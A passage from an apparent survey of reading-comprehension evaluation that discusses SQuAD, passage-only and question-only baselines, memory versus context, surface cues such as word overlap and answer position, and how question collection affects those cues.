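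A plausible passage can also be wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes a search engine that in May 2024 returned advice to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Both answers were faithful to pages the system had found, the first a forum joke and the second a satirical article. A reading test rewards this kind of dependence on the passage, but a model that answered from memory would have served the users better.

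Often the prompt does not indicate whether to trust the passage or memory. If a model gets the sentence "The capital of France is London" and the question "What is the capital of France?", both "London" and "Paris" are reasonable answers. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) add a third input, the intent w, which tells the model either to follow the context or to ignore it. In the notation above, f(p, q) becomes f(p, q, w). They count a model as correct on an example only if it answers "London" under one instruction and "Paris" under the other. They also describe a user who gives a model an opinion article and asks for its main argument, and then for criticisms of that argument. The first request calls for the article and the second mostly for outside knowledge, so how far the model should rely on the same passage depends on the request.

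Pham Van and Tran treat the choice between passage and memory, when the model has no instructions, as a matter of probability. When the two disagree, the odds that the passage is right and memory wrong are the odds before looking at this case, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence would be if the passage were right than if memory were. As an invented example, suppose that in some collection the passage is right in three such disagreements for every one in which memory is right. The model has given the same remembered answer every time someone asked, and such consistency is six times as common when its memory is right. The odds become 3 × 1/6, or 1 to 2, so memory is more likely to be right. If the starting odds were 12 to 1 in another collection, the same evidence would leave odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the passage. A model that sees only one passage and one question cannot tell which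 collection they came from.

Test designers can decide whether a model should answer from the passage or from real-world facts, and their decisions differ. SQuAD's reference answers come from the passage, so a model that follows a false passage gets full marks. Pham Van and Tran's benchmark keeps the question fixed and varies whether the supplied facts are right, missing, wrong or mixed, but it scores answers against the real world, so a model that follows false facts is marked wrong. If a chat model ignores an altered SQuAD passage that it wasn't told to trust, it may still have understood the passage.

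### From a high score to comprehension

The argument that a high score shows comprehension goes like this:

1. The system scores highly on the benchmark.
2. Only comprehension would produce such a score on these items.
3. Therefore, the system comprehends.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues trace this reasoning to Alan Turing, who in 1950 considered the question "Can machines think?" too ill-defined to discuss and replaced it with a test of behavior. On SQuAD 1.1, premise 1 has been true since 2018. The rest of the argument depends on premise 2, which is a claim about the test-takers as well as the items.

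Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that a short test can often show whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. Let H be the set of ways in which people interpret a concept, right or wrong, and L the set of ways in which language models interpret it. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions on which anyone with a wrong interpretation in H will make at least one mistake. It is a valid test for models when L = H, though it is enough for L to contain nothing outside H. If models can go wrong in ways that people don't, they can pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong. For example, GPT-4o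 correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then correctly answered that they didn't rhyme.

The framework concerns concepts such as the haiku, and Mancoridis and colleagues expressly exclude single facts, so it applies to SQuAD only by analogy, but the analogy is close enough to be worrying. A person who finds the right words in paragraph after paragraph has almost certainly read those paragraphs, partly because few people know English Wikipedia well enough to answer from memory.

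Premise 2 can be false even for people. Psychologists and test makers use the term "passage dependence" for the principle that people should need the passage to answer the questions. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* reports that undergraduates scored well above chance on the reading section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, without the passages. In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) write that it is reasonably well established that people can do this, even on carefully constructed tests. The SAT questions were multiple choice, and the options offer hints, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to SQuAD.

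The most direct evidence against premise 2 would be a system that plainly does not comprehend the passage but gets the same score, such as one that never receives the passage or one that only looks for shared words. The Stanford baseline provided part of this evidence. Other evidence against the premise would be a high-scoring model that keeps its answer when the passage is changed to make another answer correct, or that loses the correct answer when the passage gains text that would not confuse any competent reader. If scores fell sharply on passages about people and places that the model could not have learned about in training, memory would be a likely source of the earlier scores. Finding the test questions in the training data is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model could have memorized the answers, not that it used them.

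Such evidence can also defeat the premise for only some items. If word matching accounts for 60 points of a score of 90, the other 30 still need an explanation. Without premise 2, the conclusion may still be true, but the score is no longer a good reason to believe it.

### Accounts that ask for more

One well-known definition of machine comprehension considers only the answers a machine gives. Sugawara and colleagues quote Christopher Burges, who proposed in 2013 that a machine comprehends a passage if it can answer any question about it that most native speakers could answer, to those speakers' satisfaction. Answering any such question is a demanding standard, and SQuAD tests only part of it. SQuAD has at most about five questions per paragraph, chosen by one person, and every answer is a span of text in the paragraph.

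Sugawara and colleagues want tests based on the psychology of reading, and they use a three-level model associated with the psychologist Walter Kintsch. The surface structure is the words and grammar. The textbase is the set of statements in the text, with local links between them. The situation model is a connected picture of what is going on, which the reader builds from the text and background knowledge. In their example story, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps and ends up in a forest. A reader can answer "Who climbed out of the castle?" from the surface structure alone. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" is meant to test the textbase, although a reader could get "forest" by looking for a place. Answering "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" requires the situation model, because the text doesn't say that someone would soon catch the princess.

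Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that test designers look for questions that seem hard when they should first decide what a system needs to understand. People also rarely think to ask about things that are obvious to them, even when a machine might miss them. For stories, Dunietz and colleagues propose four kinds of content: where things are, what happens in what order, what causes what, and why characters act as they do. In one of their stories, a dog called Rover runs out into the rain and straight back inside. No span of the story fully explains why he came in rather than staying where he was, because a full answer includes that it was raining, that things indoors don't get rained on, and that most dogs would rather stay dry.

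One study tested XLNet, which had reached human-level F1 on SQuAD 1.1, with 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from an English exam for Chinese students. XLNet got 37% right, compared with 15% for chance and an average of 96% for two people. When it had to answer every wording of the same question correctly, its score fell to 20%, while the people still got 93%. Two stories are a small sample, the wrong options deliberately used tempting words from the text, and XLNet dates from 2019, so the result can't be used to judge current models. But it shows that a model could match people on SQuAD and still do badly on questions that people find easy.

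Ray Choudhury and colleagues reply that the right content is not enough either, since a model can extract it with a shallow trick or reproduce it from memory. They require a system to perform the task correctly, to rely mainly on information that a competent person would find relevant, and to keep doing so when the material changes in ways that such a person could handle. People need not already use that information. A system that predicted patients' health from drug interactions nobody had noticed would meet this requirement, but one that used the release dates of Marvel films would not.

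The argument for SQuAD's format is that its narrowness can make it useful. Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) note in *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* that restricted answers such as spans are easier to score than free text, but admit that the restriction often introduces shortcuts. Some applications also need little more than finding the right words. Even Dunietz and colleagues concede that existing tests may be good enough for a chatbot that looks up customers' questions in product documentation.

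The extractive format also makes it easy to test whether a model's answer depends on the passage. A researcher can replace "gravity" with "magnetism" in the passage and use a short script to check whether the answer changes to match. If the researcher changed the weather in Rover's story, a person would have to write a new explanation of what Rover did and judge whether the model's explanation agreed with it.

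## Removing the passage or the question

The simplest way to alter a passage is to remove it. If a system still answers correctly, the question did not require the passage. Removing the question instead shows how often a system can find the answer from the passage alone. A partial-input baseline is the score of a system given only the passage or only the question. Researchers normally delete the same part from every training and test item, then train a new model from scratch so that it has a chance to learn any patterns in the remaining part.

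Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran passage-only and question-only tests on five benchmarks because many reading-comprehension papers did not report such scores. They left the models' designs unchanged and corrupted the data. For the passage-only tests, they kept each passage with its answer but assigned it a random question. For the question-only tests, they randomized the passage.

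A question-only test is awkward to run on SQuAD because a span-extraction model needs a passage to pick its answer from. Kaushik and Lipton therefore built a fake passage for each question. They took the answers to all the questions on the original passage, shuffled them and filled the gaps between them with random words. For the passage on precipitation, the fake would contain "graupel", "gravity" and "within a cloud" among unrelated words.

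Here are some of the results. The SQuAD scores are F1 and the others are accuracy, in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Who-did-What | Gated attention reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
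| bAbI, task 3 | Memory network | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| bAbI, task 18 | Memory network | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| bAbI, task 20 | Memory network | 100 | 70 | 100 |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a book, the question is the next sentence with a word missing, and the reader chooses among ten words. The earlier sentences didn't help with missing prepositions, which a reader can often guess from the sentence around them. Who-did-What removes a person's name from a sentence in a news article and supplies another article about the same events. It excludes questions that a reader could answer by picking the most frequent name, but a model that wasn't shown the question still got 52.2%, compared with roughly 30% for guessing among an average of 3.5 names. bAbI is a set of 20 tasks with text generated from templates, and on several of them the passage or the question alone was enough.

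Some of these results show weaknesses in the models as well as the tests. Extra information should not make a good model worse, so a memory network that scores 39% with the question and 60% without it has not learned to use the question. How much a score drops without the passage also depends on the model. When the missing word in the Children's Book Test was a name, the memory network lost 6 points (from 35.0 to 29.1), while the stronger gated attention reader lost 24 (from 74.9 to 50.6).

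Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD was "unusually carefully-designed". It did better than bAbI, but both of its low scores are weaker evidence of careful design than they appear. If QANet had been able to recognize the four or five real answers in a fake passage, it could have picked one at random and been right at least a fifth of the time, but its exact-match score was 0.6%. Apparently it couldn't find the answers among the random words, so the test is a poor measure of how much the questions reveal about their answers.

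The passage-only model, QANet, matched the reference answer exactly 10.9% of the time. SQuAD has an average of 4.6 questions per passage, mostly with different answers, so a model that can't use the question could hardly score more than about 22%. QANet scored about half of that on passages with thousands of possible spans, so some phrases evidently look like answers regardless of the question.

QANet, like other SQuAD readers before BERT, also had very little stored knowledge of the world, so its failure without a passage isn't evidence about pretrained models, which may have learned the answer in training. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) ran similar tests with the large version of BERT in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. Its F1 on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 91.5 to 12.0 when they removed every word of the question, but this doesn't test memory,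 because a model can't recall the answer to a question it isn't given. They reported no score without the passage for SQuAD or the other extractive sets, since a closed-book test needs a generative model.

### Removing sentences and words

Other experiments take away only part of the passage. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, took 50 random questions from SQuAD's development set and counted how many sentences a person needs to answer each. Of the 49 they judged answerable, 92% needed one sentence, 6% needed two and 2% needed three or more. A typical one-sentence question asks where Tesla returned to in 1873, and the passage has "In 1873, Tesla returned to his birthtown, Smiljan." The question they judged unanswerable asks which famous English Victorian author's papers are in a library. The passage names Charles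 Dickens, but a reader has to already know who he was.

They then trained a reader called DCN+ on only the sentence containing the answer. Its F1 was 85.1, compared with 83.1 when it was trained and tested on whole passages. The shorter text contains fewer wrong spans, and DCN+ doesn't have to find the right sentence. When a second model chose the sentences, F1 fell to 80.6.

In Sugawara and colleagues' experiment, BERT scored 68.5 when given only the sentences that shared the most words with the question. It scored 90.3, barely below its score on the original passages, when given every sentence in shuffled order. A high SQuAD score is therefore mostly evidence about reading single sentences, and little evidence about whether a model can follow a paragraph. These results don't show that the models weren't reading, since a person would also answer the Smiljan question from one sentence.

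A model can also keep the same answer when most of the question's words are removed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested a 2017 reading-comprehension model and left the passage unchanged. They measured each question word's importance by how much the model's confidence in its answer fell without that word. They then removed the least important word and measured again, repeating this as long as the answer stayed the same. They also tried removing other words of low importance to find the shortest questions.

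In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla uses the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. The procedure reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Reduced questions averaged 2.27 words. On 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, people's F1 fell from 80.6 with the full question to 31.7 with the reduced one.

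This does not necessarily mean that the model was ignoring the questions, because the procedure searches for whichever words can be removed without changing the answer, and such a search will find odd cases. When Sugawara and colleagues instead kept only the question word, such as "who" or "when", BERT's F1 was 15.2. BERT is a different and better model, but the size of the difference suggests that it matters a great deal which words remain. A model of this type also cannot reject "did" as a question, because it must return some span and was never trained to be unsure about nonsense. When Feng and colleagues added that training, the average reduced question grew to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

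The model's answer is harder to justify in another of their examples, where the passage says where the Panthers and the Broncos each practiced before the Super Bowl and the question asks about the Broncos. "Broncos" was the first word removed. Without it, nobody could tell which team the question meant, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. A more direct check would be to replace "Broncos" with "Panthers" and see if the answer changes.

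### What the scores can and can't prove

Suppose a question-only model gets 50% on a test and a model with the full input gets 80%. The full model may still read the passage for every question, not just for the 30 points that separate the scores, as the meteorologist did with "gravity". As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, a high partial-input score proves that the data contain a cue, but not that any particular model relies on it. To find out whether a model uses the cue, a researcher has to test the full model on altered items. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with proposing this in 2022 for models that compare two sentences.

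A high partial-input score still counts against the test, for reasons Sugawara and colleagues explain. Let f be a model, x an item with the correct answer y, and σ an operation that removes some feature, such as the order of the words. If f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y, then the item is solvable without that feature. Any one model is enough to show this, even if it isn't the model of interest. If f(σ(x)) is wrong, we can conclude only that this model failed, since another might succeed. The argument is more reliable for a whole test than for a single item, particularly in multiple choice with four options, where a model that has lost all useful information will still get about one item in four right by guessing.

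So a low score proves much less than a high one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this with an artificial dataset. Each item has two sentences, and the task is to say whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They added a code word to each sentence, chosen so that the pair of code words gives the label:

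| First sentence | B in second | D in second | F in second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so the code word in one sentence gives a partial-input model no information about the label. A model that sees both sentences can get a perfect score from the two code words without understanding either sentence.

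They found a milder version in SNLI, a real dataset of this type. A BERT model given only the second sentence scored 70.1%, compared with 88.3% for one given both. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised the score to 74.6%, solving 15% of the items that had seemed to require both sentences. For example, given the noun "camera" and the sentence "The young boy is crying", the model correctly chose the label "contradiction"; children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

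Feng and colleagues rightly cite the favorable verdict on SQuAD as an example of reading too much into a failed baseline. The most obvious cue in SQuAD is the words that a question shares with the passage, and nobody can identify those words from the question or the passage alone. A dataset that a reader could solve entirely by matching words might well produce scores as low as 4.0 and 14.8.

### Scores with and without the passage

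Multiple-choice questions are easier to answer without the passage, because the options contain hints. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) fine-tuned ELECTRA, a pretrained model, on RACE++, a large set of English exam questions for students in China, with and without the passages. It got 85.0% with them and 57.3% without, where chance is 25%. The model without passages also got 54.0% on a different test it hadn't trained on, so it had learned something more general than the habits of one set of exam writers.

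One question asks for the name of Mina's sister, and the options are Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Anyone can rule out David without reading the passage. To measure how far a model can narrow the options this way, Liusie and colleagues use the effective number of options, 2^H, where H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y) and P(y) is the probability that a model that hasn't seen the passage gives to option y. If the model gives all four options equal probability, the result is 4. If it gives David zero probability and the other three equal probability, the result is 3. If it gives all the probability to one option, the result is 1.

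Three graduate students answered the 100 questions with the lowest values and the 100 with the highest, all without passages. They got 92% of the first group right and 32% of the second. The model was therefore mostly using knowledge that people also have, which an exam candidate could use too.

Careful design can remove this advantage. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) includes a set of 200 speeches on controversial topics, where the question is whether the speaker is for or against. Each topic has equal numbers of speeches on both sides, so knowing about the topic doesn't help predict the answer, and the passage-free model scored 50%, which is chance. This design is close to the previous section's definition of dependence, because the same question has different answers for different passages.

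A small gap between the scores with and without the passage can also mean that the model is bad at reading. In *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023), a model answered exam questions written for learners of English. At an intermediate level it got 90.4% with the passage and 50.4% without. At an advanced level it got 56.9% with the passage and 51.4% without. The gap shrank because the model got much less out of the harder passages, not because the questions were easier to guess.

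Current models can answer far more questions from memory, so the best way to keep their scores low without the passage is to ask about events that happened after training. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this process. A program collects the last 24 hours of news, and GPT-4.1 writes questions about each article and discards unclear ones. One day's set from March 2025 has 2,350 questions and cost about $4. In the open-ended version, the answer is a short span copied from the article.

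| Gemma 3 27B on OKBench | Without the article | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 17.2% | 89.8% |
| Multiple choice | 54.0% | 96.2% |

For at least 72.6% of the open-ended questions (89.8 − 17.2), the model answered correctly only with the article. In multiple choice, the minimum was only 42.2%. Without the article, the model scored higher on multiple choice than on open-ended questions, and random guessing explains only part of the difference. A model that knew 17.2% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would get about 38%, so the options must also have helped it recognize or rule out answers.

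Some of the questions were not about new events, such as one that asked when George Foreman was born. Human annotators checked 200 questions, and only 66% passed for both clarity and freshness. Other annotators guessed the answers to 100 questions before reading the articles and got 10 right, then got all 100 right after reading them.

Models can rank differently without a source than with one. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asked models for lists of facts from Wikipedia tables, with and without the source page. GPT-5.4 mini remembered more of the facts, scoring 27.0 without the page to Gemma 4 31B's 16.0. But Gemma was better at getting them from the page, scoring 80.5 when given it to GPT-5.4 mini's 75.8.

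Telling a model to use only the passage does not replace this comparison. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) give that instruction but also include a closed-book test, because they note that the instruction can't stop a model from recognizing text it has seen before. Some benchmark builders also use closed-book tests to decide which questions to keep. For *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, three models were tested on all 1,604 questions without the files, and the builders dropped the 190 questions that at least two models got right. Such a filter depends on the models available at the time, and a later model may be able to answer some of the remaining 1,414 questions without the files.

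## Surface cues that point to the answer

A model can answer many SQuAD questions by picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question, then picking a phrase of the right type from that sentence, such as a date for "when" or a person for "who". If the sentence has several such phrases, the model takes the one with the most question words nearby. Shared words, answer types and positions in the passage are surface cues, features that help predict the answer even if the model doesn't understand the passage.

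A model can answer some questions by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question, then picking out the type of answer the question word requires. This works on a question from *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018): "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" One sentence of the passage contains "Sony", "Pictures", "hackers" and "e-mails", and no other sentence shares nearly as many words with the question. That sentence also contains the only time mentioned in the passage, "November 2014", which is the correct answer. The neural reader BiDAF gave the same answer when the researchers cut the question down to the single word "When".

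The rule fails on a question from *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017): "On what date was the record low temperature in Fresno?" One sentence gives the date of the record high, July 8, 1905, and then, after the word "while", the date of the record low, January 6, 1913. "Temperature" and "Fresno" come shortly before the 1905 date, and "record" and "low" come shortly after it. Only "record" and "low" are close to the 1913 date, so the rule returns the date of the record high. People understand the sentence easily because they know that "while" separates its two halves.

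### What simple rules achieve

The sliding-window baseline in the first SQuAD paper uses shared words but not answer types. For each candidate phrase, it counts the words and word pairs shared by the question and the rest of the phrase's sentence. It keeps the candidates with the highest count and chooses among them with another word-matching method, borrowed from work on MCTest. Its F1 on the test set was about 20, compared with 4.3 for random guessing.

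Finding the sentence that contains the answer is easier than finding the answer within it. Trischler and colleagues scored each sentence by the words it shared with the question, giving more weight to words that occur in few sentences. The top-scoring sentence contained the answer to 79.4% of SQuAD's development questions. But a count of shared words hardly distinguishes between phrases in the same sentence, because nearly the same words surround them all.

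Rajpurkar and colleagues built a feature-based statistical baseline that scored an F1 of 51.0. It was no better than this simple count at finding the right sentence, but it was better at picking out the answer within it. Its 180 million features included the type of phrase that tends to follow each question word, and pairings such as "cause" in the question with "under" beside the candidate answer. Without the features for particular words and grammatical paths, its F1 on the development set fell to 35.8. It did best on dates (72.1), where a passage usually has few candidates, and worst on verb phrases (31.2).

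Weissenborn and colleagues turned the rule into a small neural model that ignores most word order. It takes the expected type from the question word, or from the noun after "what" or "which", and gives each span of up to ten words the score

type score + context score.

The type score depends on how well the span and its neighbors fit the expected type, and the context score depends on how many question words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words of the span. The team then built FastQA, which uses a recurrent network to read the passage one word at a time. Its input also marks each passage word that appears in the question. Unlike most competing models, FastQA has no layer that compares the question with the passage word by word.

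| Reader | F1 on SQuAD's development set |
|---|---|
| Sliding window | 20.2 |
| Feature-based model | 51.0 |
| Type and context scores only | 56.2 |
| Recurrent network without marks | 58.2 |
| The same network with shared words marked | 71.8 |
| FastQA | 76.3 |

Marking the shared words added 13.6 points. On the test set, FastQA reached 77.1, almost level with BiDAF's 77.3 and the 77.9 of Microsoft's r-net at the end of 2016. The model with only type and context scores was 20 points below FastQA, so the plain rule was not enough for a competitive score.

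Weissenborn and colleagues examined some of FastQA's answers by hand to find out whether it was following the rule. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers and accounted for 35 of 55 errors, including errors like the one about Fresno. The errors are better evidence because a careful reader would also give most of the 44 correct answers, but would have no reason to make the mistakes that following the rule produces.

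### What remains without word order

Sugawara and colleagues (2018) found that the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question for 76.3% of SQuAD's development questions. The BiDAF model had an F1 of 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. When it was given only the first two words of each question, its F1 was 25.0, and with the first four words it was 44.6.

They then separated out the questions that BiDAF got completely wrong when given only the first two words and whose answer was not in the sentence most similar to the question. These made up 15.7% of the total. Given the full question, BiDAF scored an F1 of 45.2 on them, compared with 77.2 overall. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of the cues, since the team chose these questions partly because BiDAF had failed on shortened versions. Four of 30 sampled hard questions were also ambiguous, compared with one in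 30 of the others.

BERT answers questions far better than BiDAF, but it can also answer without much of the passage's grammar. In their later experiments, which included the sentence-shuffling test, Sugawara and colleagues also removed function words (such as "the" and "of") or shuffled individual words. They tested BERT after normal training and after training on passages altered in the same way.

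| Change to the SQuAD passage | F1, normal training | F1, trained on altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | |
| Function words removed | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 82.4 |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 35.9 | 68.0 |

The shuffled passages keep more structure than the table suggests. The researchers cut the text into segments as long as the answer and shuffled the segments, so that the answer would stay in one piece. If the answer has five words, the shuffled passage still consists of five-word stretches of ordinary English.

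In another test, they replaced every word in the passage and question with a part of speech and a number, so that "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" became "noun27 noun28 noun29". A word had the same label in a passage and its question, but different labels in other passages. BERT still scored an F1 of 61.2 when trained on this text, although it could not have remembered facts about noun27 or known what any of the nouns or verbs meant. It could therefore get about two-thirds of its normal score without remembered facts or word meanings, but it may not have worked this way when it had the real words.

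### Why training favors cues

About a third of SQuAD's training questions have their answer in the first sentence of the passage. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on only those questions. Its F1 on the normal development set was 37.5, compared with 85.1 after training on a random sample of the same size. The model trained on first-sentence answers scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was anywhere else. Shuffling the sentences in the same training passages raised the overall score to 81.9, so the questions were good enough to learn from.

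Ko and colleagues also found a correction that leaves the passages alone. Let pᵢ be the model's probability that the answer starts at word *i*, and bᵢ a value based on how often training answers fall in that part of the passage. During training, the combined probability is

softmax(log pᵢ + g log bᵢ),

where softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and g is a weight that the model learns. Because b already supplies the information about position, the model gains little by learning it again. At test time the researchers drop b and use p alone. This brought the F1 to 81.6.

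The position experiment by Ko and colleagues shows only that a model will learn a position cue if the cue never fails in training. Ordinary SQuAD training evidently does not produce a position bias, since BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.7 on questions with answers in the first sentence and 88.6 on the others.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared position with the other cues. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions where three cues all pointed to the answer: it was in the first sentence, it was in the sentence with the longest run of words from the question, and it was the only name or date of its type. They then tested the models on questions where only one cue worked. The models scored highest when only position worked, and they learned most of this ability within the first several hundred training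 steps.

Adding training questions on which a cue fails can help. Once the position cue failed on 70% of the training set, the model performed equally well on questions where the cue worked and questions where it failed. For word matching and answer type, a gap remained at almost every proportion, and Shinoda and colleagues conclude that rebalancing the data is not enough. That standard may be too strict, because a question that repeats the passage's wording, or that has only one possible date as an answer, is easier for careful readers too. Some gap would therefore remain even if the model had stopped relying on the cue.

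To control for surface cues, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, made two versions of each item. They reworded SQuAD questions by machine-translating them into German, then Chinese, then back into English. In the hard version, the passage contains several phrases of the type the question asks for, so the reader has to recognize the paraphrase. For the easy version, they deleted the sentences with the competing phrases. For "When did Luther graduate?", the hard passage gives both the year he entered university and the year he received his master's degree, and the easy one gives only the year of the degree.

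BiDAF had an F1 of 69 on hard questions when it trained only on hard ones, and 55 when 90% of its training questions were easy. With mostly easy questions, it often learned little more than to answer "when" with a date. BERT also learned the easy version faster, reaching an F1 of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps, compared with 350 for the hard version. To reach an F1 of 91, it needed 96 units of its last layer for the easy version and 384 for the hard one.

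Training changes a model's parameters in whatever direction most reduces its average error at that moment, which at first means learning the cue. If the cue answers nine questions in ten, the tenth adds little to the average error, and Lai and colleagues suggest that this is too little to make the model learn anything more sophisticated. A model that could learn to recognize paraphrases may therefore not learn to do so from a particular dataset.

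These readers all trained on thousands of benchmark questions. A chat model that gets only a prompt has less chance to pick up the habits of SQuAD's crowdworkers, but it may still rely on surface cues. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of models that learn from examples in the prompt, lists word overlap and position among their shortcuts. It reports that errors are less likely when the answer is at the beginning or end of the text.

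### Other ways to collect questions

SQuAD's questions contain surface cues largely because crowdworkers wrote them while looking at the paragraph, and it is hard to ask about a sentence without repeating its names and nouns.

NewsQA's question writers saw only a headline and a summary, so they had less of the story's wording to repeat. When Trischler and colleagues used their sentence count to pick the sentence containing the answer, they picked correctly for only 35.4% of NewsQA questions, compared with 79.4% for SQuAD. The length of the news stories explains little of this difference. When the team joined SQuAD paragraphs into passages of about 40 sentences, longer than a typical NewsQA story, the method still found the right sentence 71.0% of the time.

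NewsQA's questions were less clear as a result. For 9.5% of them, the workers agreed that the story had no answer, and for another 4.5% they could not agree on one. The same four people had an F1 of 69.4 on NewsQA and 80.7 on SQuAD. In the 2018 samples, Sugawara and colleagues judged 22 of 60 NewsQA questions ambiguous, compared with 5 of 60 from SQuAD. One of the NewsQA questions is "What was the name of the flight?" Its reference answer is "93", so a reader who answers "United Airlines Flight 93" gets only partial credit. Some of NewsQA's extra difficulty therefore comes from unclear questions and reference answers rather than from the reading.

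Natural Questions uses queries that people typed into Google without having seen the passage, so they couldn't have copied its wording. This seems to have weakened the word-matching cue but not the position cue. Shinoda and colleagues estimated how many kilobits it takes to encode the right answers while a model is still learning them. Fewer kilobits mean easier learning. With BERT on SQuAD, the figures were 4.65 for questions where only position worked and 4.94 for those where only word matching worked. On Natural Questions, they were 6.28 and 12.24.

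Builders who start from search queries also have less control, because they have to find a passage for each query, and the answer may occur in it more than once. Ko and colleagues handled repeats by training on the first occurrence, a common choice that itself moves answers toward the start of the passage.

To build AdversarialQA, Bartolo and colleagues (2020) had people write questions while a model tried to answer them, aiming for ones it got wrong. Questions that can be answered from a simple cue are unlikely to meet that aim. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022). They paid workers $2 per question and an extra $1 if the model UnifiedQA answered it incorrectly.

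| | Ordinary questions | Questions written against UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 72.4% | 27.1% |
| Average of eight other models | 81.6% | 67.4% |
| People | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Questions judged valid | 92.0% | 88.7% |

The questions were harder for the other models too, and the gap between those models and people grew from 7.5 to 18.3 points. But the other models lost only 14 points, while UnifiedQA, the model the workers were trying to fool, lost 45. Much of the difficulty was therefore specific to UnifiedQA. The paper cites other researchers' concerns that such questions follow one model's quirks and can leave out whole kinds of language that the model already handles. Its own results fit the first concern. A low score on such a test is also hard to compare with a low score on an ordinary one, because the builders chose questions based on what a model got wrong.

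### When a cue is harmless

People also use cues. Someone looking for a date in a long document will scan for numbers and familiar names before reading closely. In experiments with altered passages, Sugawara and colleagues took 20 SQuAD questions that BERT had answered correctly and checked whether a person could still find good grounds for the answer. A person could do so for all 20 when the function words were removed, and for 14 when the words within each sentence were shuffled. BERT scored 87 and 71 on the same questions, so people managed without normal grammar about as well as BERT did. It would be unfair to say that a model hasn't read the Sony passage just because it started by looking for "hackers" and a date.

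Weaker cues, though, affected people less than they affected one model. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured how much the grammar of each question differed from that of the sentence containing its answer. As the difference grew, their feature-based model's F1 fell, but people's scores stayed about the same. People may have used the matching words when they were there, but they evidently didn't depend on a similar sentence structure.

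A cue is harmless if the reader uses it to find a candidate answer and then checks that answer against the passage. The University of Wrocław put a version of FastQA trained on SQuAD into a chatbot, and *A Talker Ensemble* (2018) reports that it often gave nonsensical answers when the text was off topic. A person scanning the same text for a date would notice that it was about something else, although the comparison is a little unfair because FastQA had to return a span.

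The Fresno example is a fairer test because the passage contains the answer and a reader only has to choose between two dates. As with the Broncos and the Panthers, a tester can change one word of the question, here from "low" to "high". A reader who starts with the nearest date but checks it would give a different answer to each question. A reader who picks the nearest date without checking answers "July 8, 1905" to both and gets one of them right.

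## Misleading sentences and altered questions

The Fresno passage happened to contain a wrong date surrounded by words that matched the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, created such problems on purpose by adding one sentence to a SQuAD passage. The sentence was worded like the question but didn't answer it, and they checked whether a model still gave the correct answer.

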